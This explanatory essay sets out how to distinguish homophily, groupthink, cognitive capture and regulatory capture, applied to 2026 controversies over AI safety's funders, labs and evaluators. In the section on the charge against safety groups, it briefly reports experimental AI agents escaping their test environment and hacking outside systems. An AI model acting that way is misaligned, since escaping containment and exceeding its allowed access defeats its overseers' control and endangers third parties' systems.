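# Homophily, Groupthink or Capture: How to Tell Them Apart, and What the Record of AI Safety Shows

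## Four explanations for agreement in a young field, and the charge against AI safety

Homophily, groupthink, cognitive capture and regulatory capture are four explanations, drawn from sociology, psychology and economics, for why people in a small field come to agree with one another or with the industry they are supposed to watch. In 2026 they became part of a political fight over AI safety, the field of research and policy work that tries to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing catastrophic harm. Many people in AI safety know each other socially, many have salaries funded by the same few donors, and a good number have worked at the companies whose products they now study. People argue over what produced these ties and how they affect judgment, but hardly anyone disputes that they exist.

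### Four explanations

Homophily is the tendency of similar people to form ties with one another. In *Birds of a Feather* (2001), a review of several decades of research on social networks, the sociologists Miller McPherson, Lynn Smith-Lovin and James Cook found it in marriage, friendship, work and casual acquaintance, with race and ethnicity dividing Americans' networks most sharply. They distinguished baseline homophily, which comes from who is around to meet, as when physicists befriend the physicists they work with, from inbreeding homophily, which is any similarity beyond that baseline. Effective altruism (EA), an early source of people and money for AI safety, is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to choose how to do the most good. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which 70% of EA's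 members leaned left, about 69% were men and the average age was 32. Because of baseline homophily alone, a member who picked friends from the movement at random would, on average, have a circle that was 70% left-leaning.

Under homophily, people who already worry about AI take jobs where others worry about it, so they agree before they form ties. No one pressures anyone else or acts in bad faith. The drawback, if there is one, is that members keep hearing the same arguments from the same sort of person, and the remedy is to recruit and socialize more widely.

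Groupthink occurs in a group that makes decisions together. The psychologist Irving Janis used the word in *Victims of Groupthink* (1972) for a failure of judgment in which members want unanimity so much that they stop weighing alternatives. His best-known case is the Bay of Pigs. In April 1961 President John F. Kennedy and his advisers approved a CIA plan to land about 1,400 Cuban exiles in Cuba and set off a revolt against Fidel Castro. Castro's army beat them within three days and captured most of the survivors. The advisers had assumed that the exiles could escape into the Escambray Mountains if the invasion failed, but about 80 miles of swamp and jungle lay between the mountains and the beach. Arthur Schlesinger Jr., a historian on the White House staff, had written Kennedy a memo against the plan but then kept nearly silent in the meetings. At a birthday party, Robert Kennedy, the attorney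 general and the president's brother, took Schlesinger aside and told him that the president had made up his mind and Schlesinger should not push any further.

Janis's first condition for groupthink was a cohesive group. He thought cohesion became dangerous when combined with other conditions: isolation from outside experts, a leader who announces a preference early, no habit of methodical search, members of similar background and outlook, and stress from a threat to which nobody sees a better answer than the leader's. He listed eight symptoms. Members feel invulnerable, assume the group is moral, explain away warnings and stereotype their opponents. They also censor themselves, mistake silence for agreement and pressure dissenters. A few appoint themselves "mindguards" who shield the leader from unwelcome views, as Robert Kennedy did.

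None of this requires malice; Robert Kennedy presumably thought he was helping. The remedies are procedural: the leader keeps quiet at first, a second team works on the same question, outsiders come in to attack the plan, and the group meets once more before acting to raise remaining doubts. Janis lists similar backgrounds among the conditions for groupthink, so homophily makes groupthink more likely, but a field can easily have one without the other. Janis was also writing about committees. A field of many organizations that never all meet has no single leader to please, though a grant committee or company board within it may well have one.

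Capture requires somebody whose job is to oversee somebody else. In cognitive capture, sometimes called cultural capture, overseers come to see the world as the people they oversee do. In August 2008, at a conference of central bankers in Jackson Hole, Wyoming, the economist Willem Buiter argued that US Federal Reserve officials had absorbed Wall Street's interests and fears as their own, without being bribed. The legal scholar James Kwak later described three channels for this influence in a chapter on the financial crisis in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), edited by Carpenter and Moss. The first is identity, because an official is more receptive to bankers' arguments if she thinks of bankers as her own kind of people. The second is status, because she may look up to them as cleverer or more successful than she is. The third is relationships, because ruling against someone she knows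 socially is unpleasant.

The industry influences the people who oversee it, and both can be sincere. Disclosure rules do little because there is no secret to disclose. Rotating staff or hiring from elsewhere to break up the contact, and giving the other side of the issue as much access as the industry has, help more.

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry steers its own regulation away from the public interest and toward the industry's interests. George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, gave the classic account in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). Firms want things only a government can give them, such as subsidies, fixed prices, or barriers against newcomers and substitutes. They offer votes and money in return, and the public rarely organizes to stop them because each rule costs each person only a little. Stigler cited the weight limits that American states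 set for trucks in the 1930s, which tended to be tighter where trucks took business from the railroads.

In capture, someone acts on purpose, though usually within the law and often in the honest belief that what suits the firm suits the country. The cure has to change incentives by limiting political money and moves between agency and industry, giving consumer advocates standing to object, or leaving agencies with fewer powers worth capturing. Carpenter and Moss warn that critics often misdiagnose capture, and Carpenter, in his own chapter, asks for proof that the industry intended the shift in policy, caused it and profited from it.

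### The field and its roots

AI safety grew up partly inside effective altruism, a movement that dates to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10% of their income to effective charities. The movement's early causes included malaria and the treatment of farm animals (Scribner, 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*). Some members, who call themselves longtermists, came to put protecting future generations first, and they ranked out-of-control AI high among the threats. However, Zachary Robinson, head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, told a reporter for eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) that global health and development have for many years received much more money than AI.

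The frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They employ many safety researchers and have long had ties to the movement. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, reportedly gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Open Philanthropy gets most of its money from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Holden Karnofsky, who once led Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic, where his wife, Daniela Amodei, is president and her brother Dario is chief executive.

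Coefficient Giving is the largest of a few philanthropic funders. The others include the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which relies largely on the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn, and Longview Philanthropy, which works with wealthy donors. The FTX Future Fund was another until November 2022, when it collapsed with Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange. Their grants support nonprofits that do technical research, draft policy or campaign. Some nonprofits are evaluators, meaning outside organizations that test a company's models or review its safety claims. METR, in Berkeley, comes up most often. Governments have their own testers, chiefly the UK AI Security Institute and, in the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both began as "AI Safety Institutes" in 2023 and changed their names in 2025.

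Whether people call themselves effective altruists is a poor guide to whether they belong to the movement. *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei insists he is not an effective altruist, and that Daniela Amodei told *Wired* in 2025 that she does not "identify with that terminology". *The soul of EA is in trouble*, an essay on the movement's own forum, describes a very large number of people who used to call themselves effective altruists and now say only that they work on AI safety. People can stop using the label and keep the same friends and funders, so counting only self-declared members will miss real ties. Counting every old conference talk will include many ties that no longer matter.

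### The charge that safety groups have captured government

Suspicion of these ties predates the 2026 dispute. In October 2023, Naked Capitalism's *"Effective Altruism" Network Infiltrates Congress, Federal Agencies* discussed a *Politico* investigation of a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers in Washington. Its headline claimed that the network was working in Silicon Valley's favor. By 2026 there were two versions of the accusation, and in the one that drew more attention, the safety groups were the ones doing the capturing.

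The events behind it began in July 2026, when OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face disclosed that experimental OpenAI agents had escaped their test environment and hacked into outside systems. A week later, about 1,300 employees of the frontier labs signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the government to slow automated AI development. On September 8, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the labs of gambling with people's lives. Fortune (2026) reported that within about 48 hours the Republican senator Ted Cruz was calling the risk "scary as hell" and Bernie Sanders was working on legislation to pause development. Dario Amodei then published an essay calling for a slower pace and for outside evaluators with standing access to the labs.

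The administration replied quickly. A Pentagon account posted "Americanism, not effective altruism". President Trump called the fear of an AI takeover a hoax, and Emil Michael, an under secretary of defense, called the movement's ideology "dangerous". David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump, spoke of a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Shyam Sankar, an executive at the defense-software company Palantir, described "overlapping institutions and fortunes" in an essay for *The Free Press*, *The Dangerous Ideology Behind the AI Warnings* (2026). By late September a memo was circulating in the White House with the claim that the movement had "built the AI-doom pipeline". Press reports later called it a White House memo, but Curi and Caputo, who obtained it, say it was written by a Trump political adviser who does not work there.

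Two publications tried to supply the evidence. One came from the Foundation for Freedom Online, a group that campaigns against what it calls the censorship industry. *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) argues that AI companies commission evaluations, safety organizations publicize alarming incidents, philanthropies subsidize the journalists who cover them, and the resulting fear gives evaluators more power. The account is coherent, but much of the support for it is biographical. One long passage concerns an adviser to an OpenAI grant program who had proposed ways to restrict Trump's Facebook account in 2021, which is evidence of his views on speech but little evidence of who writes AI rules.

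In *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, published in the conservative student newspaper the *Stanford Review*, Wang (2026) argues from the timeline. He points out that Representative Ted Lieu, a Democrat, introduced an AI Kill Switch Act two days after the Hugging Face disclosure, that the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced an amended bill the same day, and that both have taken donations from Anthropic. He adds that two nonprofits, Guidelight and Encode AI, helped organize the employees' letter, and he traces their leaders or funders back to effective altruism. The donations are relevant to regulatory capture by Anthropic, since they came from an AI company, but they hardly bear on capture by philanthropists. Some of the other links are very weak. One is an account on the EA Forum, which anyone can open. The same method would link David Sacks, who edited the *Stanford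 Review* as a student, to Peter Thiel, who co-founded both the newspaper and Palantir, and to Sankar, who works at Palantir, but those links would not show that the three coordinated anything either.

The autumn's events fit badly with the idea that safety groups had captured the executive branch, since its senior officials were denouncing those groups by name. In October a new federal body, the Super Intelligence Force, asked Emil Michael, a surprising choice, to set up AI incident reporting, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). It is less clear whether safety groups had captured Congress or the press.

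### The counter-charge

Tyler Johnston, who founded a watchdog group critical of AI companies, directed the accusation back at the people making it. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) used AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 Twitter posts, identified dozens of accounts that were promoting the attack on AI safety, and sorted their posts into nine lines of argument, from "doomer cult" to criticism of METR. All nine were already in circulation, and posts making each one jumped right after Coxon's resignation thread, which by then had 173 million views. Many of the posts came from an overlapping set of accounts with links to the White House, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the *All-In* podcast and political groups including Leading the Future, Innovation Council Action and Alliance for the Future. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a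 committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections), started with more than $100 million from Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president.

Johnston concedes that the safety side also has well-funded groups working hard to get their message out, and that they deserve skepticism too. He also concedes that some of the heaviest posters had no known industry ties. These included Brian Roemmele; Mike Adams, who calls himself the "Health Ranger"; and Jim Stewartson, a critic on the left who thinks safety fears are industry hype. Johnston's figures show who posted heavily, but they are weaker evidence of coordination, since such a widely read thread would by itself make everyone with a view post at once. Both sides also have political funding. Hashim and Irwin report that by mid-October, Leading the Future had gone a quarter without new donations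 and the PACs that favor AI safety had become a major funding force.

### The charge that industry has captured the safety groups

Other critics accept most of the same ties but think the influence runs the other way. Williams, in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (2026), wants people he calls humanists to take the lead instead. The journalist Judd Legum, in *Is AI safety a smokescreen?* (2026), found Amodei's proposals "relatively toothless" and saw no substantive sign that Anthropic was slowing its own work. The philosopher Émile Torres, in *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (2026), worries about Anthropic's sale of shares to the public, which Torres expects to send billions of dollars to the movement. Some evidence supports this worry. Redwood Research, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, runs on a grant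 from Coefficient Giving, and Stan, in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026), reports that the next wave of such money depends on two AI companies' stock market listings.

The fullest version of the charge concerns evaluators. Twelve organizations that call themselves the AI Evaluator Forum published a letter on how evaluators should work inside the labs, and one of its conditions was meaningful independence. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) maps their funding and staff. He finds that billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities, that these charities set up evaluators, and that people move freely among the companies, charities and evaluators. He borrows METR's own test, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew every detail of a conflict would trust the assessment materially less, and invites readers to imagine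 the same arrangement with BP and Shell as the companies. He allows for exceptions, such as the Center for Democracy and Technology, and says he is describing a structure and accuses no individual.

That argument establishes a conflict of interest, meaning a tie that a reasonable outsider would expect to affect a judgment, whether or not it does. To show capture, Bak-Coleman would also need evidence such as a softened report or a warning that an evaluator held back, and he offers no such case. The conflict alone may be enough to damage the public's trust, which is what he mostly writes about.

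A cruder theory holds that the companies invented the danger, whether to advertise their products or to win rules that shut out competitors. The blogger Scott Alexander, a longtime sympathizer of effective altruism, answered it in October in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026). He argues that experts with no company ties are just as worried, and that the executives gave the same warnings before they had companies. Dario Amodei took part in a long recorded discussion of the risks from superintelligence in October 2013, when he did not work in the technology industry. This rules out the idea that the fear began as marketing. It is much weaker evidence against cognitive capture, which also works on sincere people, or against Stigler's theory, in which firms need only want a rule that helps them.

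### What would tell the two charges apart

Page Hedley's career fits several explanations for the field's agreement. He joined OpenAI in 2017 as its policy and ethics adviser, later ran the AI program at Longview Philanthropy, and now heads Guidelight. Bak-Coleman sees this as a revolving door between the industry and the people who are supposed to check it. Wang, who also cites a talk Hedley gave at an effective altruism conference in 2016, sees it as evidence that the movement is behind the slowdown campaign. In Alexander's account, Hedley proposed at OpenAI in 2017 that rival labs form a coalition to avoid an arms race, failed to persuade Brockman, and has wanted roughly the same thing for nine years. Homophily alone would produce the same résumé. Telling these explanations apart requires looking at what people in the field do: how widely their published views range, what conditions come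 with their money, how they treat dissenters, and whether their decisions favor the people they are close to.

The two charges lead to different predictions about that sort of evidence. If safety groups have captured government and the press, we would expect officials and reporters to take up the groups' proposals even when those would cost AI companies a lot, and the companies to fight back. If the industry has captured the safety groups, we would expect the groups to avoid proposals that would seriously hurt the companies, such as a ban on building superintelligence, and to go easiest on the labs where they have the most friends and money.

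The explanations could also be mixed, with one company using the safety groups to obtain rules that burden its rivals more than itself. Anyone who alleges this has to say which company, because the industry is divided over regulation. Anthropic is the main funder of Public First, a political group that favors regulation, while Brockman's money went to Leading the Future to keep regulation away. The evidence would be in the details of the rules, in thresholds, exemptions and compliance costs that a large firm can absorb but a small one can't.

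Evaluators inside the labs are the clearest test of which side has captured the other, because each camp of critics already cites them as proof. The Foundation for Freedom Online fears that these evaluators will gain power over the companies, while Bak-Coleman fears that they will be too close to the companies they oversee. Such an evaluator will eventually misjudge a model. If the safety groups are the captors, evaluators should tend to overstate risks and warn of dangers that never appear in use. If the companies are the captors, evaluators should tend to understate risks, and a second evaluator with no ties to the lab should find problems that the first one missed.

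## What each explanation predicts and how much each kind of evidence can show

Critics on both sides of the 2026 dispute relied mostly on evidence of who had worked where, who had paid whom, and who had spoken at whose conference. All four explanations predict such ties, because each involves friendship, contact or money. A fact helps us choose between two explanations only if it is more probable under one than under the other. The ratio of these two probabilities is called the likelihood ratio, and when it is close to 1, the fact should hardly change anyone's mind.

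### What ties can't show

Suppose a boy named Joey jumps off a bridge and his friend Ian jumps too. Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, list reasons why Ian might do it. Joey's example may have inspired him. Or the boys may have become friends through a shared love of roller coasters, and the taste for thrills behind that love also led them both to jump. Or both may have been on the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in November 1940, when it was collapsing and jumping was safer than staying.

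The two statisticians proved that data on friendships and behavior can't, in general, separate Joey's influence from the shared taste. Joey's behavior yesterday is a clue to his taste for thrills. Because friends tend to have similar tastes, it is also a clue to Ian's, which affects what Ian does today. So Joey's past behavior will predict Ian's future behavior even if neither boy influences the other. Controlling for Ian's own past behavior doesn't remove the problem, and neither does adding a third friend to the data or assuming that every relationship between variables is linear.

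Measuring more traits helps only if they are the right ones. In a careful study of instant-messaging users, Aral and colleagues matched people on 46 characteristics before estimating how much of an online service's spread was due to influence. Any unmeasured trait that affected both friendships and adoption would still have looked like influence.

A cleverer approach relies on one-sided friendships. If Ian names Joey as a friend but Joey doesn't name Ian, influence should run mainly from Joey to Ian. Christakis and Fowler looked for that asymmetry when they studied the spread of obesity. Shalizi and Thomas simulated a network of 400 people in which nobody influenced anybody and a hidden trait drove both friendships and outcomes. The asymmetry still ran in the direction that influence would produce in about 77% of 5,000 runs.

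Copying among friends can also be mistaken for the effect of a trait. In another simulation, people with the same fixed trait tended to be friends, and everyone started with an opinion chosen by coin flip. At each step, one person copied a friend's opinion. The trait soon predicted the opinion, although it had no effect on it, and the correlation changed sign within a single run. Suppose a survey found that effective altruists who work on AI favor a pause far more than other AI researchers do. The respondents could have copied their friends, even if their philosophy had no effect on their policy views.

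Friends also live through the same events, which can make them act alike even if they don't influence each other. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) discusses this problem alongside homophily. The lab employees' open letter came only a week after the Hugging Face disclosure. An organized network or alarming news that reached everyone on the same day could have produced the signatures that quickly.

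The most direct solution is to observe the hidden trait, which for AI safety means finding out what people believed before they had the job, the grant or the friends. Dario Amodei's recorded discussion of superintelligence in 2013 is such evidence, but only for one person. A dated record of the opinions of a whole cohort of newcomers would be more useful than network maps.

### What it takes to prove capture

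Carpenter and Moss wrote their standard of proof because they thought scholars and journalists were finding capture almost everywhere. They compare the usual evidence to a bitter argument between a father and son a few days before the father is murdered. The argument justifies investigating the son, but not convicting him. Their standard has three parts, and an accuser who can't show all three should say so.

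The accuser must begin with a *defeasible* account of the public interest, meaning one specific enough that evidence or argument could show it to be wrong. Carpenter and Moss don't require a particular source for this account, which could come from the repeated choices of democratic majorities or from a cost-benefit analysis. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggests using statutes that have survived challenge in court. People who argue about AI usually skip this step, although it is where they disagree most. Someone who thinks the chance of catastrophe is negligible will see almost any costly safety rule as serving the safety groups instead of the public, while someone who puts the chance at 20% will think the lack of such a rule serves the companies.

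Next the accuser has to show that policy moved away from that public interest and toward the industry's. Carpenter and Moss say labor unions or activists could also be the captors, since they may value safety or the environment more than the public does. The same test therefore applies to the charge that safety groups have captured government.

Finally, the accuser must show that the industry intended the shift and that its efforts to bring it about plausibly caused an appreciable part of it. Evidence of motive alone is not enough. In 1892 the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that had created the Interstate Commerce Commission, because the commission would come to take the railroads' view. His letter, which scholars have quoted ever since as proof of capture, shows that he expected capture but not that the commission went on to favor the railroads.

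Checking the historical evidence undermined a claim of capture about the Federal Radio Commission's 1927 refusal to open more of the spectrum to broadcasting. Later writers took the refusal as a classic example of incumbents shutting out competitors, but *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, the conclusion to Moss and Carpenter's book, reports essentially no historical evidence of capture. Wallach's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a critical review of the book, explains that engineers worried about interference, manufacturers worried that existing radios would become obsolete, and amateurs didn't want to lose their frequencies. Broadcasters were divided, and some of them were the strongest supporters of expansion.

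Almost nothing passes this standard. Carpenter and Moss think the Civil Aeronautics Board, which used to restrict competition among American airlines, comes closest, but even there they find industry action hard to prove. They accept that they will miss some real capture. They apply the same standard to cultural capture, so a change in officials' outlook counts only if firms deliberately worked to produce it for their own benefit. That excludes much of the unplanned influence that James Kwak described. For cognitive capture in this weaker, unplanned sense, an investigator can at most show that people's judgments moved toward the company's interest after contact began, and that the judgments of similar people without the contact didn't.

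Shapiro (2012), in *The Complexity of Regulatory Capture*, proposes a lower bar. He would presume capture whenever an agency consistently adopts the policies the regulated firms favor, and let the agency rebut the presumption. His reason is that most American regulatory statutes ask for as much protection as is reasonable, while firms nearly always want less. This approach is attractive when documents are hard to get, but it would also presume capture in innocent cases, because firms often know things that regulators need to know and sometimes the policy they want is a good one. Shapiro's example of clear capture is the Minerals Management Service, which oversaw offshore drilling before the Deepwater Horizon spill in 2010. But Christopher Carrigan, who studied the same agency for Carpenter and Moss's book, found that putting energy production first had broad public support and that elected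 legislators had given the agency conflicting goals.

The legal scholar Cary Coglianese doubts that anyone can measure capture precisely. In The Regulatory Review's *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture*, he writes that scholars have no accepted unit to count, and asks whether one slightly weakened rule or one missed inspection would be enough. Each part of a capture claim is also hard to establish. We can observe lobbying, but to show that it influenced a regulator, we would have to know what the regulator would have done without it. If lobbying cuts the cost of a rule from tens of billions of dollars to a few billion, whether the industry gained depends on whether we compare the result with the stricter rule or with no rule. Laziness, shortsightedness and incompetence also produce bad policy.

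Those doubts matter for AI policy, where many rules are new and there is seldom a long series of decisions to compare. An investigator can still choose a unit in advance, such as a grant decision or an evaluation report, and compare all the cases that involve connected parties with all those that don't. Wallach's complaint is harder to answer. He points out that someone who alleges capture doesn't have to show why a policy is bad, because they can dismiss anyone who defends it as captured too. He also criticizes one of the book's contributors for using data that couldn't distinguish capture from business winning arguments fairly. Safety groups and their opponents can also win arguments fairly.

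### When agreement deserves trust

If everyone in a field agrees, the reason may simply be that they are right. The philosopher Helen Longino, in *The Fate of Knowledge* (2002), set out four norms that a community should meet before outsiders trust what it agrees on:

- It has public forums for criticism, and members treat criticism as seriously as original research.
- Members take up the criticism, so that over time their beliefs change in response to it.
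- Members share public standards of evidence, which a critic can appeal to.
- Members have equal intellectual authority, tempered by real differences in expertise, so that an argument doesn't win because its author has money or power.

An essay contest for critics would satisfy the norm about forums, but it would satisfy the norm about uptake only if someone could point to a decision that changed because of it. Equal authority will be the hardest norm to achieve in a field with a few dominant funders, because a grantmaker's opinion counts for more than its arguments deserve.

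*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) provides a little evidence on how well AI safety papers fit these norms. Navaie coded ten papers on alignment, the technical problem of keeping highly capable AI systems compatible with human values. Nine discussed their limitations or remaining risks in some substance. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. Navaie coded all the papers alone, and with so few papers the true rate of independent checking could be as high as 28%. The study had no comparison group of ordinary machine-learning papers, so it can't show whether the field is unusual.

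In *When is consensus knowledge based?*, Miller asks what best explains a group's agreement. He argues that knowledge is likely to be the best explanation when three conditions hold, each a matter of degree. The members must mean the same thing and use the same standards of evidence. Varied kinds of evidence must appear to support the same conclusion, with nobody ignoring or suppressing contrary evidence. And the members must be socially diverse.

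People who endorse the same text may not agree on what it means, which is easy to overlook. In 1994, delegates to a United Nations conference in Cairo agreed on a document about population policy while leaving terms such as "reproductive rights" open to different interpretations. An open letter asking governments to slow AI could similarly collect signatures from people who want very different things.

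Miller argues for diversity with a thought experiment about passive smoking. In it, studies of several kinds all find that passive smoking doesn't cause lung cancer, but you then learn that tobacco companies helped to pay for every one of them. Knowledge is no longer the best explanation of their agreement. You would regain some confidence if a second group of researchers reached the same conclusion, and that group had different funders and included both smokers and nonsmokers. By the same reasoning, agreement among ten AI safety organizations with one funder is weaker evidence than agreement among three with different funders, assuming the work is equally good. The philosopher Alvin Goldman makes a similar point about followers of a guru. He argues that a second person's agreement adds evidence only if that person was more likely to agree if the claim was true than if it was false.

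Agreement can also be partly deliberate. In 1956, leading geneticists wrote a report for the US National Academy of Sciences on the effects of atomic radiation and concealed major disagreements about safe doses. They worried that physicists would otherwise claim authority over the subject, and they thought the public coped badly with uncertainty. Experts who want to influence AI policy have the same temptation. Comparing what they publish with what they say in an anonymous survey would help reveal any disagreement they conceal.

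A wrong consensus can also have more than one cause. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, doctors agreed that excess acid caused stomach ulcers, when the real cause was usually a bacterium. A prominent scientist had published work that seemed to refute the bacterial theory, the stomach seemed too acidic for bacteria to survive, and drug companies had little reason to promote a one-time cure over a lifetime of antacids. The error served the companies' interests, but capture doesn't explain the whole episode.

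A few dissenters also don't prove that debate is open. Miller imagines 100 people, each with a 95% chance of holding some belief. The chance that all 100 hold it is under 1%, but the chance that more than 90 do is about 97%. Most fields with a near-consensus will therefore have a handful of dissenters, whatever caused the consensus.

A community can go wrong even when all its members are honest, sensible and free to speak. The philosopher Kevin Zollman (2007) used a computer model of scientists choosing between two methods without knowing which is slightly better. Each scientist uses whichever method looks better, then learns from her own results and those of the colleagues she hears from. If everyone hears everything, an unlucky early run can persuade the whole community to abandon the better method, and then nobody collects the data that would show the mistake. When scientists hear from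 fewer colleagues, someone who hasn't heard about the unlucky results keeps using the better method. Zollman found that communities could be more reliable when members knew less about one another's results, but they also took longer to reach the right answer.

His later paper, *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010), adds that extreme starting opinions can help in the same way as sparse communication, because stubborn people give unpopular theories a fair test. Combining the two makes outcomes worse, because disagreement then lasts too long. Wu and O'Connor (2023), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, also warn that maintaining diversity can stop a community from settling quickly on a successful theory. Sparse communication helps less when the better method is easy to recognize.

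AI safety researchers share offices, conferences and online forums, so the danger Zollman describes is at least plausible for them. Nobody in his model feels pressure or serves an interest, so close communication alone could lead a field to converge too soon on a research agenda. A critic who saw only how narrow the agenda was might call it groupthink.

### How to recognize suppressed dissent

Every field rejects some dissenters because they are wrong. Miller mentions the few scientists who deny that HIV causes AIDS. The mainstream has marginalized them, but the consensus against them is still sound. We can therefore learn rather little from harsh treatment alone.

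The social scientist Brian Martin, who has studied the suppression of dissent since 1979, instead recommends checking whether other scholars with the same performance got the same treatment. Martin (1998), *Advice for dissident scholars*, calls this the double-standard test. Suppose a university denied someone promotion for publishing too little. If it promoted colleagues who had published just as little but had always let the boss add his name to their papers, the stated reason looks doubtful. Martin also looks for patterns, such as attacks on one critic of pesticides after another.

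He later applied the test to Waney Squier, a British doctor who testified for the defense in alleged shaken baby cases. Britain's General Medical Council brought a charge against her, and one criticism was that she had commented on biomechanics, which was outside her expertise. Martin (2020), in *Has Squier been treated fairly?*, notes that an expert who supported the mainstream diagnosis had done the same without criticism. Squier's own testimony had also been praised when she gave it for the prosecution. Comparing how one person's testimony is received on each side gives unusually good evidence, because the person's ability stays fixed and only the side the testimony helped changes.

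Martin relied mainly on Squier's own account, and he says that proof that the council had also acted on complaints about prosecution witnesses could overturn his conclusion. He considers the double standard the most reliable of five indicators. The others are whether the attack came right after the person spoke out, whether the attackers had more power, whether they complained to an employer or regulator before approaching the person, and whether they were willing to discuss the issue. None of them is conclusive, partly because people who attack dissenters usually believe they are doing the right thing.

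The test has two weaknesses in a small field. It requires someone to judge that two people's work is equally good, and the people best qualified to judge may share the majority's opinion. It also covers only dissenters who spoke up. If people stay silent because they expect punishment (a chilling effect), the most successful suppression will leave no cases to compare, and only confidential surveys or interviews are likely to detect it.

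### The four tests

The table lists the results we would expect from the four tests under each explanation. It assumes that AI companies are the possible captors and that researchers, evaluators, funders and officials should act as a check on them. For the opposite charge, safety groups replace the companies as the possible captors, and officials and reporters are the people they may have captured.

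| Test | Homophily | Groupthink | Cognitive capture | Regulatory capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range of published views | Narrower than among outside experts, but newcomers held similar views before they joined. Public and private opinions match. | Narrower in print and in meetings than in confidential surveys. | Views move toward the companies' outlook after contact with them, in private as well as in public. | Wide on most subjects, with a gap around rules that would cost the companies most. |
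| Conditions on funding | Few restrictions. Funders choose people who already agree with them. | Few written restrictions. Committee members keep doubts about a favored grant to themselves. | Few written restrictions. Money favors work that accepts the companies' assumptions. | Terms that protect the companies, such as a veto over publication or the loss of money after an unwelcome result. |
| Treatment of dissent | Critics have fewer friends in the field but get the same treatment as others whose work is as good. | Colleagues press doubters to fall into line, whether or not the doubt threatens a company. | People listen to company staff and discount equally qualified critics as naive. | Penalties fall on critics who threaten the companies' profits or preferred rules, and the companies help to impose them. |
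| Decisions that favor connected parties | Connected parties apply more often and may win more often, but they meet the same bar. | Favored plans get little scrutiny, whether or not they help a connected party. | Familiar companies and people get the benefit of the doubt, so their bar is lower. | Decisions repeatedly help the companies at the public's expense, and records show that the companies sought them. |

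Some of the explanations predict the same evidence. Three of the four predict few written restrictions on grants, so finding none is evidence against regulatory capture but does almost nothing to distinguish the other three. A narrow range of published views could come from homophily, groupthink or cognitive capture, and to tell those apart an investigator has to find out what people think privately and what they thought earlier. Regulatory capture should narrow the range only around rules that would cost the companies a lot. Treatment of dissent separates the explanations better if the investigator compares critics of the companies with critics of the field's own beliefs. Groupthink should hurt both groups, while regulatory capture should mainly hurt critics of the companies.

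Decisions about connected parties are probably the most informative, because similarity of opinion alone can't easily explain a lower standard for them. Favoritism between friends could still explain it, with no company's interest involved. Economists check for a lower standard with an outcome test, which compares how chosen candidates with and without connections perform afterward.

### A worked example

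Bayes's rule shows how far a piece of evidence should move an opinion. It is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. The new odds are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. All the numbers that follow are invented, and the example treats both kinds of capture as one explanation.

Suppose you start with a 20% probability that the industry has captured a field, which is odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. You then find that the field has dense ties to the industry. You estimate the probability of seeing such ties at 0.95 if the field is captured and 0.90 if it isn't, since a small technical field will have them anyway. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, so the odds rise to 0.264. Mapping the ties has therefore raised the probability of capture from 20% to about 21%.

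Next, an audit of grant decisions finds that connected applicants faced a lower bar. You put the probability of this finding at 0.6 under capture and 0.1 without it, a ratio of 6. The odds rise to 1.58 and the probability of capture to about 61%. If the audit had found the same bar for all applicants, the ratio would have been 0.4/0.9, and the probability of capture would have dropped to about 10%. An audit is worth paying for because either result was possible and would have changed the estimate.

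Multiplying the ratios assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent once you know whether the field is captured. That means a lower bar is equally common among captured fields whether or not their ties are dense, and likewise among uncaptured fields. This could easily be false. Friends do one another favors even when no industry is involved, so a lower bar may be more common in uncaptured fields that are close-knit than in those where people are strangers. If your figure of 0.1 came from fields of strangers and the right figure for a close-knit field is 0.3, the ratio falls from 6 to 2 and the final probability from 61% to about 35%.

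Double counting causes a larger error. If two newspapers report the lower bar and you multiply the odds by 6 twice, the probability rises to about 90%. But if both reporters worked from the same leaked spreadsheet, the second story added no evidence, and you should have stayed at 61%. Much of the published evidence about AI safety has this problem, because critics cite one another and write about the same few donors, grants and careers.

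Picking out the worst case can mislead in a similar way. If 200 fair grant decisions each have a 1% chance of looking like favoritism to an outsider, the chance that at least one looks bad is about 87%. A critic who searches all 200 and publishes the worst would therefore probably have a case that looks like favoritism even if there were none. The audit in the example avoids this by comparing the bar for all the connected applicants with the bar for all the others.

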